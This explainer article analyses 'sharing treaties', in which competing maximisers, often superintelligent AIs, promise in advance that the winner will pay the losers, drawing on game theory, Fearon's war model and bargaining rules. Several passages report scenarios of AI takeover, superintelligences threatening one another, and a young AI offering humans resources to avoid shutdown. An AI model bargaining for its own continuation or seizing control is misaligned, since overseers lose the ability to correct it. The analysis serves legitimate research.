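# Treaties to share the winnings: can competing maximisers promise that whoever wins will pay the losers?

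## Promising before a contest that the winner will share

In a sharing treaty, rivals promise before a contest that whoever wins will give part of the prize to the losers who made the same promise. The subject belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to decision theory, the study of what it is rational for a single agent to choose. Much of the writing on it concerns artificial agents, because a very capable machine might win so completely that nobody could make it share afterwards. The same reasoning applies to any contest with a large prize and an uncertain winner.

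Suppose that one of two rivals with different goals will win most of what is at stake, and that each has an equal chance. Before they know which of them will win, each publishes a promise: "If I win, I give a share to every rival that published this promise." An agent that has published it is a signatory. The promise is conditional because it commits the winner to share only with rivals that would have shared in return. A rival that stayed silent gets nothing, whereas an unconditional sharer would pay even rivals that would never have paid it. Publishing the promise is easier than honouring it, and most of the difficulties below arise from that difference.

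### Some terms from game theory

The rivals are maximisers, meaning that each picks whatever it expects to satisfy its own goals best. The standard example is a machine that wants only paperclips. Given two plans, it picks the one it expects to produce more paperclips, and it has no separate wish to be fair or to keep its word. It can conflict with its rivals without hating them, because they want to use the same matter for something else.

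Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies an agent's goals. When the outcome is uncertain, a maximiser calculates the expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possibility by its probability and adding the results. An even chance of 8 or 2 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximiser would choose that gamble over a sure 4 but not over a sure 6.

Many goals show diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. A traveller in the desert may need the first litre of water to survive but gains little from the twentieth. This is the main reason a treaty might be worthwhile. The winner gives up resources that matter little to it but a great deal to the loser.

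An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the right would risk a collision, and so is everyone driving on the right. These two are about equally good, but some equilibria are bad for everyone in them. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects sit in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves six; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both confess and serve six years instead of the one they would have served by staying silent. The reference entry *Acausal Trade* attributes this outcome to causal reasoning. A player who considers only what its own choice will cause always finds it better to defect,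 which here means confessing, so two such players defect on each other.

A sharing treaty has the same structure if each rival secretly decides before the contest whether it will pay. If its rival intends to share, an agent does better by planning to keep everything, because it keeps all its winnings if it wins and still receives a share if it loses. If the rival also plans to keep everything, the agent avoids paying for nothing in return. Keeping everything therefore looks better in both cases, but if the treaty was worth making, two agents that keep everything do worse than two that share.

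The treaty is in one respect harder to keep than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The suspects choose without knowing what the other will do, whereas the winner already knows it has won when it chooses, and the loser may have no move left. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, treats a race to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with general abilities at or above the human level) as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He contrasts this with most competition in life, which has many rounds, so a player who cheats in one can suffer for it in the next. He adds that even such a race has intermediate steps at which the parties can cooperate or not. Those steps help while the race is under way, but the winner's payment to the losers is due only after it ends.

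The signatories therefore need precommitment. *Believable Promises*, an essay on treaties between AI systems, describes this as committing in advance to an action that will not benefit the agent when the time comes. A guest can precommit to walking home from a party by handing over the car keys at the start, but not by merely announcing the intention, however sincerely.

### Three questions about the treaty

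One can judge whether the treaty is worth signing before the outcome by assuming that the winner will pay, then comparing the gamble each agent faces with and without the treaty. This comparison has to be made while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* likens such agreements to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only before lightning strikes the house. Similarly, a rival that had become certain of winning would have no bad outcome to insure against, and so no reason of its own to sign.

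Once the contest is over, a self-interested winner seems to have no reason to share, because sharing would only reduce what it has. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI offers them a large fraction of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The piece advises refusing, partly because such a machine probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. Only the AI would ever owe anything under that bargain, whereas either party to a sharing treaty could have ended up owing the other. But the winner faces the same temptation to keep everything in both cases.

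The philosopher David Gauthier gave a more hopeful answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* reconstructs his argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, because agents with this disposition gain more utility from dealing with one another than they could without it. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier calls such an agent a constrained maximiser. The second step is crucial, because one can accept that an agent benefits from being disposed to keep bargains and still doubt that it is rational to keep this one after winning.

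McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that this thesis is logically independent of Gauthier's account of a fair arrangement. Likewise, two rivals might agree on the right shares but have no reason to believe that either would pay after winning, or they might trust each other completely but disagree about how large the shares should be.

A treaty that works between two reliable agents who have found each other is weak evidence that the practice would survive in a population where some agents never sign, some sign without meaning to pay, and some share with everybody. The practice is an equilibrium only if an agent surrounded by signatories gains nothing by dropping the promise or faking it. A treaty could be worth signing for everyone at the start, and honest winners could always pay, but it could still decay if impostors did slightly better than the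 agents they imitated.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea has no single founding text. Its parts come from philosophy, international relations, fiction and essays on the future of AI, and each source lacks something that the published sentence above contains. Gauthier's cooperators, for example, all still have something to offer one another, so his argument does not have to cover a winner who needs nobody. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Tomasik credits with an early form of the argument, observed that two perfectly informed states should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war, with terms that roughly follow each side's chance of winning. Such a settlement replaces the contest, so it does not depend on a winner paying a loser who can no longer enforce payment.

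In 2007, a participant on a mailing list suggested making a public promise to a hostile AI that might one day take over. If humanity ended up with a friendly AI instead, the friendly AI would recreate the hostile one and test it. The copy could finish the calculation it cared about if it spared humanity, and would be switched off if it did not. This was at least half a threat, and it relied on the hostile AI being unable to tell whether it was the copy. Others on the list reworked the proposal into something closer to mutual cooperation. A later essay, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, connects a similar scheme to a trade between possible worlds where humans succeed in giving AI the goals they intended and possible worlds where the AI takes over. The trade could benefit both sides because, for some human values, each additional planet adds less value than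 the one before.

The most complete early statement of the idea is a story by Scott Alexander, *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, written in about 2011 or 2012 and reposted in 2017. In it, a superintelligence called 9-tsiak has the goal of maximising a variable, A. Within moments of waking, it works out that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind and that any older one would have an unbeatable lead. So it decides to negotiate its surrender in advance, and builds a model in its own mind of the rival it fears most, the oldest superintelligence in the universe.

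The model is frightened as well. When the oldest superintelligence awoke, it did not know it was the oldest, and on the evidence it had then, it too should have expected to be the weaker party. Alexander has the model explain this with two civilisations a thousand light years apart. When a superintelligence awakens in one of them, either it is the first, or the other civilisation has already produced one that will eventually arrive. Each superintelligence therefore promises to protect the other's values if it proves the stronger, as long as this is not too inconvenient. The stronger might merge its goals with the weaker's or leave the weaker alone in its own star system. The model reckons that each party gives up a little to replace an even chance of annihilation with near-certain survival.

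9-tsiak then restates the bargain conditionally, saying it will compromise with every superintelligence that has made the same commitment. This is very nearly the sharing treaty, but the commitments are not published. 9-tsiak has no message from its rival and relies on a simulation of what the rival would agree to.

The argument in this passage depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that all reasonable superintelligences will make the commitment, which a theory of the practice would have to establish. The second is about diminishing returns to utility, which the argument seems to assume, as a reader called aphyer noted under the 2017 repost of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. A machine whose utility rises in proportion to its paperclips would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of them than half a universe for certain. Such an agent has much less reason to sign,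 and it is not unusual, since "make as many as possible" is about the simplest goal a designer could write down.

The older machine then makes a stranger demand, that 9-tsiak spare the biological civilisations from which other superintelligences might one day come. It threatens to destroy any superintelligence that has not agreed. Its reasoning relies on a theory of rational choice in which an agent's policy can matter even to whether the agent comes to exist. Several readers objected, including Loquat, who argued that an AI that already exists might do better to make peace with the rivals it meets and conquer every civilisation that has not yet built an AI. This objection does not undermine the earlier bargain, because there each party has something to offer if it wins. But it does show how much the choice of who can join matters, because existing powers could keep all their promises to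 one another while preventing anyone else from joining.

Tomasik's 2013 essay considers a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of controlling the first AGI. Tomasik argues that both can expect more from a compromise than from fighting for everything, because each can concede what it cares about least, and neither has to give the other's goals any moral weight. He also thinks the easiest time to divide up the reachable universe is before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes, while the factions are still close enough to deal with each other. As in Fearon's argument, the parties settle while both still have power, so they mostly avoid the harder problem of a promise that must be kept after one side has won completely.

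The reference entry *Values handshakes* quotes a later essay in which Alexander returned to the theme. In it, an AI that wants paperclips meets one from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. If they went to war, each would risk losing, both would use up resources on weapons, and even the victor might be badly weakened. These are good reasons to settle early, but they support a sharing treaty only indirectly. A treaty that divides the winnings after a contest does not in itself prevent the contest, though rivals who expect a share even if they lose may devote fewer resources to avoiding defeat.

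Of these texts, *Believable Promises* comes closest to a published peace treaty between maximisers. A newly created AI, the Rogue, considers joining a coalition of AI systems, and the coalition's negotiator promises resources for the Rogue's own goal, perhaps making paperclips. To make the promise believable, the coalition would run on published source code and spread the evidence so widely that later tampering would be impractical. The Rogue needs only enough evidence, short of proof, to make the promise worth accepting after a discount for doubt. But this is an offer from an established group to a newcomer, and the two sides do not exchange identical promises while equally uncertain which of them will have to hand over resources.

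Forethought's more recent *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* applies the idea to governments. It compares a future in which major powers agree to share power before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, with one in which they do not. Without an agreement, one power eventually pulls ahead, it is then too late to negotiate, and the losers end up with nothing. With an agreement, enforcement relies partly on third parties and partly on AI that helps the powers bind themselves. 9-tsiak had only its simulation, so it could use neither of these.

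### An example with two states

Two rivals, A and B, both believe that each is equally likely to win. The winner will hold 100 units of resources and the loser 25. The total is 125 whoever wins, so the contest only decides who gets the 75 units that neither is guaranteed.

Each agent's utility is the square root of the resources it holds:

u(x) = √x

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's resources (utility) | 100 (10) | 25 (5) |
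| B's resources (utility) | 25 (5) | 100 (10) |

Utility in the example is the square root of resources, so returns diminish and four times the resources bring only twice the utility. The square root is a convenient choice, and the figures would be different if utility were proportional to resources. The example also leaves out any losses from fighting and assumes that neither agent gets any utility from what the other does with its resources.

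A sharing treaty between A and B sets one number, the transfer t from winner to loser, which leaves the winner with 100 − t and the loser with 25 + t. At t = 0 there is no treaty, and at t = 37.5 the two hold equal amounts. Before the outcome, each agent compares an even chance of √(100 − t) or √(25 + t) with an even chance of 10 or 5. After the outcome, the winner compares √(100 − t) with 10 and prefers the 10 for every t above zero.

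## Working out whether the parties gain

Suppose that the winner will pay, and let p be an agent's chance of winning. If the treaty would give the agent the same amount whoever wins, it should sign when

u(promised share) > p × u(winning everything) + (1 − p) × u(losing)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of competing without a treaty. An agent's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount it values exactly as much as this gamble, so the test is whether the promised share is larger than the certainty equivalent. If the parties' certainty equivalents add up to less than the total at stake, there is some division that all of them would sign. The surplus is what remains after each party has received its certainty equivalent.

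Many treaties would transfer only part of the prize, so each agent would still prefer winning to losing. The left-hand side is then also a gamble, with a smaller payoff for winning and a larger one for losing.

A surplus can come from diminishing returns, from uses of the prize that serve more than one goal, or from resources that the rivals no longer spend on fighting each other.

### Diminishing returns

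In the square-root example from Forethought's essay on early agreements, rivals A and B each have an expected utility of 7.5 without a treaty, halfway between 10 for winning and 5 for losing. With an equal split, each holds 62.5 units whoever wins, for a utility of about 7.91. Each agent expects 62.5 units on average either way, but the treaty removes the uncertainty, and any agent with diminishing returns would give up some units for that.

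Each agent's certainty equivalent here is 7.5 squared, or 56.25 units. Together these come to 112.5, which leaves a surplus of 12.5 units out of 125. The first few units transferred bring much of the gain, because the first unit is worth twice as much to a loser holding 25 as to a winner holding 100. A transfer of 10 units raises each agent's expected utility from 7.5 to about 7.70, which is about half the gain from transferring the full 37.5.

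When the transfer is small, a party can also gain despite more doubt about whether the other will pay. Suppose A would certainly pay but is unsure about B. A gains from the equal split only if B is at least 72 per cent likely to pay, whereas 56 per cent is enough for a transfer of 10 units. If B is more likely to cheat than to pay, A should not promise anything.

A and B would each refuse the equal split if their own chance of winning were above about 58 per cent, so this treaty works only when the contest is fairly close. In Forethought's other example, the stakes are much higher and the treaty works across a much wider range of odds.

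In that example the United States and China compete for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing 0, and a power with chance p of winning has an expected utility of 4p. At even odds this is 2, the utility of 100 units. Each power would therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to an even chance of winning 10,000. After each receives 100 units, 9,800 remain.

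| Stronger power's chance of winning | Its certainty equivalent | Weaker power's certainty equivalent | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

An equal split would give each power 5,000 units and a utility of about 3.70. Both would accept it as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. If one power had a 99 per cent chance, a deal would still be possible, but that power would demand at least 91 per cent of everything.

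These figures depend heavily on the assumptions of logarithmic utility and a single unit left for the loser. With the same stakes and square-root utility, the certainty equivalent at even odds is about 2,550 units, the surplus falls to 49 per cent, and both powers accept an equal split only if each has between about a 30 and 70 per cent chance of winning. The model is good evidence that the gain could be very large, but much weaker evidence of its size, because nobody has measured a great power's utility function over the resources of the future.

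Tomasik notes that only one party needs to have diminishing returns for both to gain. If A's utility were proportional to its resources, A would value the contest at 62.5 units and B would still value it at 56.25. Both would benefit from a deal that gave A 65 and B 60, whoever won. An equal split would leave A no better or worse off, so B would have to offer A more than half in return for security.

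It is harder to say which agents have diminishing returns. Tomasik mentions egoists who want one immortal copy of themselves, perhaps with a few backups, and people who want the human race to survive. Both wishes take few resources to satisfy on a cosmic scale. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar division in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into the society they want, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies. Each side gets a future close to the best it could have had.

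But the same essay warns against assuming that limited resources can always satisfy selfish wants. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more monuments than a rival has. An agent with a mixture of wants will satisfy the limited ones first and spend nearly all its other resources on the unlimited ones. When the stakes are very large, the remaining disagreement may therefore be mostly between linear goals, for which twice the resources bring twice the value.

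### Why the surplus shrinks as the odds become clear

Forethought argues that two powers with diminishing returns should sign as early as possible, even if one is already ahead. If both use the same evidence and reason correctly, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. If they expected the stronger power's chance to rise from 90 to 95 per cent, they would already put it at 95. News will still move the odds, but on average tomorrow's estimate equals today's, which makes the estimate what mathematicians call a martingale.

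The surplus, plotted against the odds, forms an arch that peaks at even odds, so a move towards the middle adds less than an equal move away from it removes. For example, if the stronger power has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the surplus is 6,016 units. If news is about to move that chance to either 81 or 99 per cent with equal probability, the surplus will become about 8,256 or 879 respectively, an average of roughly 4,570.

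Any utility function with diminishing returns produces an arch, not just the logarithm. If both sides have linear values, the surplus from this source is zero at all odds and they lose nothing by waiting. The argument assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, revise them correctly on shared evidence, and face the same stakes later as now. In a related result, Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off when agents share risks in competitive markets, provided that their combined demand matches that of one hypothetical agent who owns all the wealth.

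Forethought finds that even when the surplus is shrinking, the favourite has a reason to delay signing if the two sides will divide the surplus in fixed proportions whenever they settle. If they divide it equally, settling now, at 90 per cent, gives the favourite about 6,990 units. Waiting for the news described above will give it either 9,560 or 5,870, a gamble it values at about 7,490. The weaker power values its side of the same gamble at only about 1,350. The two values add up to less than 9,000, so the weaker power can offer the favourite 8,000 today and keep 2,000, and both will prefer this to waiting.

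The calculation also assumes that agents know their own utility functions. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling through hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A power that signs early could make the same mistake if it doesn't yet understand what it could do with the resources it gives away. Waiting reduces the surplus, but an agent that waits might learn what the prize is worth to it, and the model doesn't include that benefit.

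### Overlap

So far each agent has cared only about the resources it holds. In practice a loser may get some value from what the winner does. Let total victory be worth 1 to each of two rivals, and let a unit spent on the rival's goal be worth θ (theta) times as much as a unit spent on one's own, where θ is called the overlap. The rival's victory is worthless at θ = 0 and as good as one's own at θ = 1.

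If both rivals have linear values and even odds, each expects (1 + θ)/2 from the contest, the average of 1 for winning and θ for losing. If they agree to split the prize equally instead, each gets ½ from its own half and θ/2 from the rival's half, which adds up to the same amount. Splitting the prize therefore gains them nothing, however much their goals overlap.

They can gain only by finding a different use for the prize. If some joint use is worth a fraction m of total victory to each of them, they should both prefer it when

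m > (1 + θ)/2

If the parties' goals don't overlap, the joint use must be worth more than half of total victory to each side. The more their goals overlap, the higher this threshold rises, because losing is less bad. Rivals with nearly identical goals therefore have little reason to negotiate. A treaty best suits agents that would get almost nothing from each other's preferred future but a good deal from some third one.

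Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists fit this description. Each side values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, so at even odds each expects 50 from the contest. In the compromise, the welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not need. They keep some of everything to preserve diversity, and add lifelike robots and simulations of wildlife in which no animal suffers. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory, so each side gets 60 for certain.

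The figure of 60 is an illustrative guess, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. If each side had valued the other's victory at 30 instead of 0, fighting would have been worth 65 and the same compromise would have failed. The example also depends on each side being able to concede something with little loss to itself, which is impossible if their values are complete opposites.

Linear maximisers can also gain if the prize contains different kinds of resources. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants paperclips, so it needs planets with iron and carbon, and another that wants happy simulated minds, so it needs stars for energy. If each got 80 per cent of its value from its preferred kind of resource, giving the planets to the first and the stars to the second would be worth 0.8 of total victory to each, compared with the 0.5 they expect from fighting.

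At even odds, two linear parties can at most double what they expected in this way, because no joint use can be worth more to either than total victory. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes this point about uses that combine two sets of values, and adds that a hundredfold gain would need a use nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, which probably does not exist.

The prospects are better, according to the essay, for goods that everyone values a little. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everyone values a thousandth as much, such as flourishing civilisations. If they all choose the shared good, each gets a thousandth of the value per galaxy from a million times as many galaxies, which is a thousandfold gain. The same arithmetic applies to a million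 equally matched rivals for a single prize, because each expects only a millionth of the value of total victory. With only two such rivals, neither would gain unless the shared good was worth more than half of total victory to each of them. The gain also depends on the parties having some goal in common and resisting the temptation to leave others to provide the shared good.

### Saved fighting

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both of them want. In his model two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two states cA and cB. If neither minds risk, A expects p − cA from fighting and B expects 1 − p − cB. Let x be A's share in a peaceful settlement. Both states prefer the settlement to war for every x between

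p − cA and p + cB

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, because war would destroy that amount. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to divide $100, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting has an expected value of $30 for each, so both gain from any division in whole dollars from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The range is wider if the players value each extra dollar less than the one before.

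The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that the states do not enjoy risk, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks indivisibility is rarely a serious obstacle, because states can add side payments, take turns or hold a lottery, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. A lottery would save agents the resources they would lose by fighting, but it would not help those whose only reason for signing is to avoid risk.

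Disagreement about the odds is a bigger problem. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each demands at least $80, and no division satisfies both. Even if each puts its own chance at only 70 per cent, each expects $50 from fighting, so no division is better than fighting for both. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so such disagreements must come from private information. The players can't resolve them simply by asking each other, because each gains from appearing stronger than it is.

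Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power. He expects the two sides to be especially likely to disagree about their odds of winning, partly because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure. He also says the model stops applying when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. An agent confident of such an advantage would save very little by avoiding a fight.

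A treaty that shares only part of the prize can still benefit both parties when they are too optimistic to agree on a fixed settlement. In the square-root example, suppose A and B each believe they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each then values the contest at 64 units, so no fixed division of the 125 available units satisfies both. But each would still expect to gain from a promise that the winner transfers 10 units to the loser. Each thinks it is more likely to pay than to receive, but 10 units are worth much more to it if it loses. Some transfer remains attractive until both put their own chance of winning above two thirds.

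### Promising a share when effort buys a better chance

A sharing treaty leaves the contest in place, so it can save resources only by giving the rivals less to fight over.

A standard model of such contests works like a raffle. Two equally skilled rivals spend x and y on the contest, and the first wins the prize V with probability x/(x + y). The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* derive what each will spend. The first rival's expected payoff is

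xV/(x + y) − x

The first rival spends until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when yV/(x + y)² = 1. The second rival does the same, so in equilibrium x = y = V/4. Each spends a quarter of the prize's value and has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of V/4. Together they spend half the prize's value without changing either side's chances. An informal agreement to spend nothing would not last, because either side could then take the whole prize by spending a tiny amount.

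Now suppose that before spending anything, A publicly promises to give the loser a fraction t of the prize if it wins, and B promises a fraction s. (In the earlier example t stood for an amount. Here it is a fraction.) Assume that each believes the other and that s and t add up to no more than 1. If A wins it keeps (1 − t)V, and if it loses it receives sV. It can therefore count on sV whatever happens, and is competing only for the difference between winning and losing:

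(1 − t)V − sV = (1 − s − t)V

B is competing for the same difference. The rivals now behave as if the prize were only (1 − s − t)V, and each spends a quarter of that. A's expected payoff is what it can count on plus a quarter of what is still in dispute:

sV + (1 − s − t)V/4 = V/4 + 3sV/4 − tV/4

A's promise lowers its payoff by tV/4, and B's promise raises it by 3sV/4. A promise therefore gives the other side three times what the promiser loses. The difference comes from both sides spending less on the contest. For a prize of 100 and promises of half the prize, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

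| | B promises half | B promises nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A promises half | 50, 50 | 12.5, 62.5 |
| A promises nothing | 62.5, 12.5 | 25, 25 |

If both promise half, winning and losing are worth the same, so neither spends anything and each gets 50. This is twice what they get without promises, so linear maximisers have a reason to want a treaty even though they don't mind risk or care what the other does with its share. But each does better by promising nothing, whatever the other does, because a promise that binds only A lowers A's payoff by tV/4. The choice of whether to promise is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even before anyone has to decide whether to pay. Making each promise conditional on a matching one removes the two outcomes in which only one party promises.

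Economists have studied almost exactly this arrangement as a form of rent-seeking, which is competition for a prize that the competitors' efforts do not enlarge. Baik (1994), in *Winner-Help-Loser Group Formation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, considered groups whose members compete separately but agree in writing that a winner will help the losers. He proved that exactly one such group forms voluntarily, and that less of the prize is then wasted. Baik, Dijkstra and colleagues (2005), in *The equivalence of rent-seeking outcomes for competitive-share and strategic groups*, showed that such groups produce the same results as teams that win together and divide the prize partly equally and partly by effort.

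According to *Strategic Groups and Rent Dissipation* (Baik and Lee, 2001), a single group benefits both its members and the players outside it. With more than two groups, nobody gains from forming them, and the players waste more than they would have if they had competed separately. Having several rival treaties could therefore be worse than having none.

The benefit to outsiders may be a more immediate problem. With three rivals, a prize of 100 and no treaty, the raffle model gives each rival a payoff of about 11. If two of them promise each other a quarter of the prize, their payoffs rise to 12.5 each. But they also compete less aggressively, so the third rival, who has promised nothing, wins half the time and gets 25. If the two promise each other half, their payoffs fall back to 11 while the outsider's rises to 44. A treaty among all three that removed any reason to fight would give each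 of them 33, which is more than the outsider gets when the other two promise a quarter but less than it gets when they promise half.

All these results assume that rivals can see the promises before they decide what to spend. *Endogenous Group Formation in Contests* (Baik 2016) found that when outsiders cannot see how a group has agreed to share the prize, groups form only in contests with four players or fewer. The promise is therefore profitable partly because it is public, which is a separate issue from whether anyone will keep it.

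### Agents that should refuse

Some maximisers have increasing returns, so the second half of the prize is worth more to them than the first. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If all the available matter is M, an even chance of using all of it is worth M²/2, and a guaranteed half is worth M²/4. At even odds, such an agent would need more than 70 per cent of the prize to give up the gamble, so no division could satisfy two of them. Tomasik thinks these agents are rare but does not rule them out. Fearon compares a leader with similar preferences to a compulsive gambler, who would sooner or later lose everything. But if the contest happens only once, there may be no later gamble in which a winner could lose everything. Two such agents could still gain from a settlement if the losses from fighting outweighed the attraction of the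 gamble.

A linear maximiser should also refuse a treaty with another linear maximiser if neither cares about the other's goal, no joint use of the resources is worth more than half of total victory, and fighting the contest wastes no resources. The maximiser gains nothing from such a treaty, so any resources spent drawing it up, or any doubt that the other side would honour it, would make signing a loss.

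## Setting each party's share

Many different treaties would usually benefit everyone, so the parties still have to choose one. In Forethought's two-power model, the prize is 10,000 units and utility is logarithmic. If one power has an 80 per cent chance of winning, then without a treaty it expects a utility of 3.2 and the weaker power expects 0.8. These are the utilities they would get from guaranteed holdings of about 1,585 and 6 units respectively. Both would therefore sign any treaty that gave the stronger power between 16 and 99.9 per cent of the total.

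### Three rules for dividing the prize

An equal split is the simplest rule. It needs no estimate of either side's strength, so neither power can improve its share by exaggerating its chances or by arming before it signs. When both have the same utility function with diminishing returns, an equal split also maximises the sum of their utilities, so people would choose it if they didn't know which power they would be. The economist John Harsanyi made the general form of this argument in 1955. Forethought compares early treaties to such a choice, but notes that real parties are only partly ignorant of their position. A power that knows it has an 80 per cent chance of winning has less reason to accept the argument.

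The parties could instead receive shares in proportion to their chances of winning, so the favourite would get 80 per cent. Fearon's negotiated settlements roughly follow this rule. Each side gets for certain what it would have won on average, and any agent with diminishing returns prefers that to the gamble. But the rule should cover only what is in dispute. In the square-root example, where the loser keeps 25 units out of 125, a rival with a 20 per cent chance of winning expects 40 units from the contest, but a fifth of the whole would give it only 25. The rule also rewards strength, because each percentage point a party adds to its chance of winning before signing adds a percentage point to its share of the prize.

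The mathematician John Nash proposed a third rule in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. If the favourite receives x units, the quantity to maximise is

(log₁₀ x − 3.2) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 0.8)

The maximum occurs when the favourite receives about 7,848 units, or 78.5 per cent. At that point, moving one more unit to the favourite would raise its gain by the same percentage as it lowered the weaker power's gain.

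| Rule | Favourite's share | Favourite's gain in utility | Weaker power's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 0.50 | 2.90 | 1.447 |
| Nash bargaining | 78.5% | 0.69 | 2.53 | 1.760 |
| Chance of winning | 80% | 0.70 | 2.50 | 1.758 |

Nash derived his rule from four conditions. The parties should leave no mutual gain unused, and identical parties should get identical treatment. The result should not depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility, and it should not change if options the parties would have rejected anyway are removed. But the rule requires each side to know how much the other would get without a deal, and each has a reason to overstate its own amount.

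The Nash share is close to the favourite's chance of winning because utility here is logarithmic. With these stakes, the two rules differ by at most about two percentage points, whatever the odds. With square-root utility, Nash bargaining would give the favourite about 82 per cent, and the favourite would refuse an equal split.

Nash bargaining also gives less to a party that dislikes risk more. In the earlier case, A and B had equal chances of winning, but A's utility was proportional to its resources and B's was the square root of its resources. The rule gives A 65.6 units and B 59.4. An agent that expects the parties to use this rule therefore has a reason to appear less worried about losing than it is.

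Other reasonable rules would set different shares. Dividing the surplus of about 8,400 units equally would leave the favourite with 58 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, would leave the favourite with 74 per cent.

Fixed shares also require the two powers to publish different promises. Under the Nash division, the favourite promises to hand over 21.5 per cent if it wins, and the weaker power promises 78.5 per cent. The simpler arrangement, in which both promise the loser 20 per cent, would still leave each power facing a gamble, which the favourite values at about 6,060 units and the weaker power at about 2,640. Those values add up to 8,700 out of 10,000, so identical promises waste about 13 per cent of the total when the odds are uneven.

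### How large a transfer changes behaviour

A treaty may also be meant to stop the rivals from doing something harmful while they compete. A transfer large enough to be useful as insurance may be too small to prevent that harm.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculated how much of their rewards players must give away before cooperating is best for each of them, whatever the others do. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects earns 1 for itself and a player who cooperates earns 3 for the other. Suppose each player keeps a fraction s of its own reward and passes the rest to the other. Cooperating then costs a player s and brings back 3(1 − s), so it pays when

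3(1 − s) > s, or s < ¾

Each player must therefore give up more than a quarter of its reward. If defecting earns a player d and cooperating gives the other player c, each can keep at most c/(c + d) of its reward.

When each player's cooperation benefits everyone a little, the required transfer grows with the number of players. If the total benefit stays the same, each of n players can keep at most c/(c + d(n − 1)). In the example, that is 60 per cent with three players and 25 per cent with ten, and it approaches zero as the group grows. But if each player's choice affects only one other player, everyone can keep 75 per cent in a group of any size, as long as each pays the player whose cooperation they need. A treaty with many signatories may therefore work better if the winner pays the most to the rivals who could have done it the most harm.

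The same reasoning applies to a contest between two equally matched rivals with linear values, each of whom can take a dangerous shortcut. A rival who takes it alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent but destroys a tenth of the prize. If both take it, their chances are even again and nearly a fifth of the prize is destroyed. Without a treaty, each does better by taking the shortcut, whatever the other does. Promising the loser 20 per cent of the prize does not change this. The loser's share has to exceed 37.5 per cent before each does better by avoiding the shortcut, whatever the other does.

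When rivals can adjust their effort gradually, as in the raffle model, even a small promise has some effect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the method to games played over time and includes an intermediate case, in which a moderate transfer produces partial cooperation but full cooperation requires a larger one.

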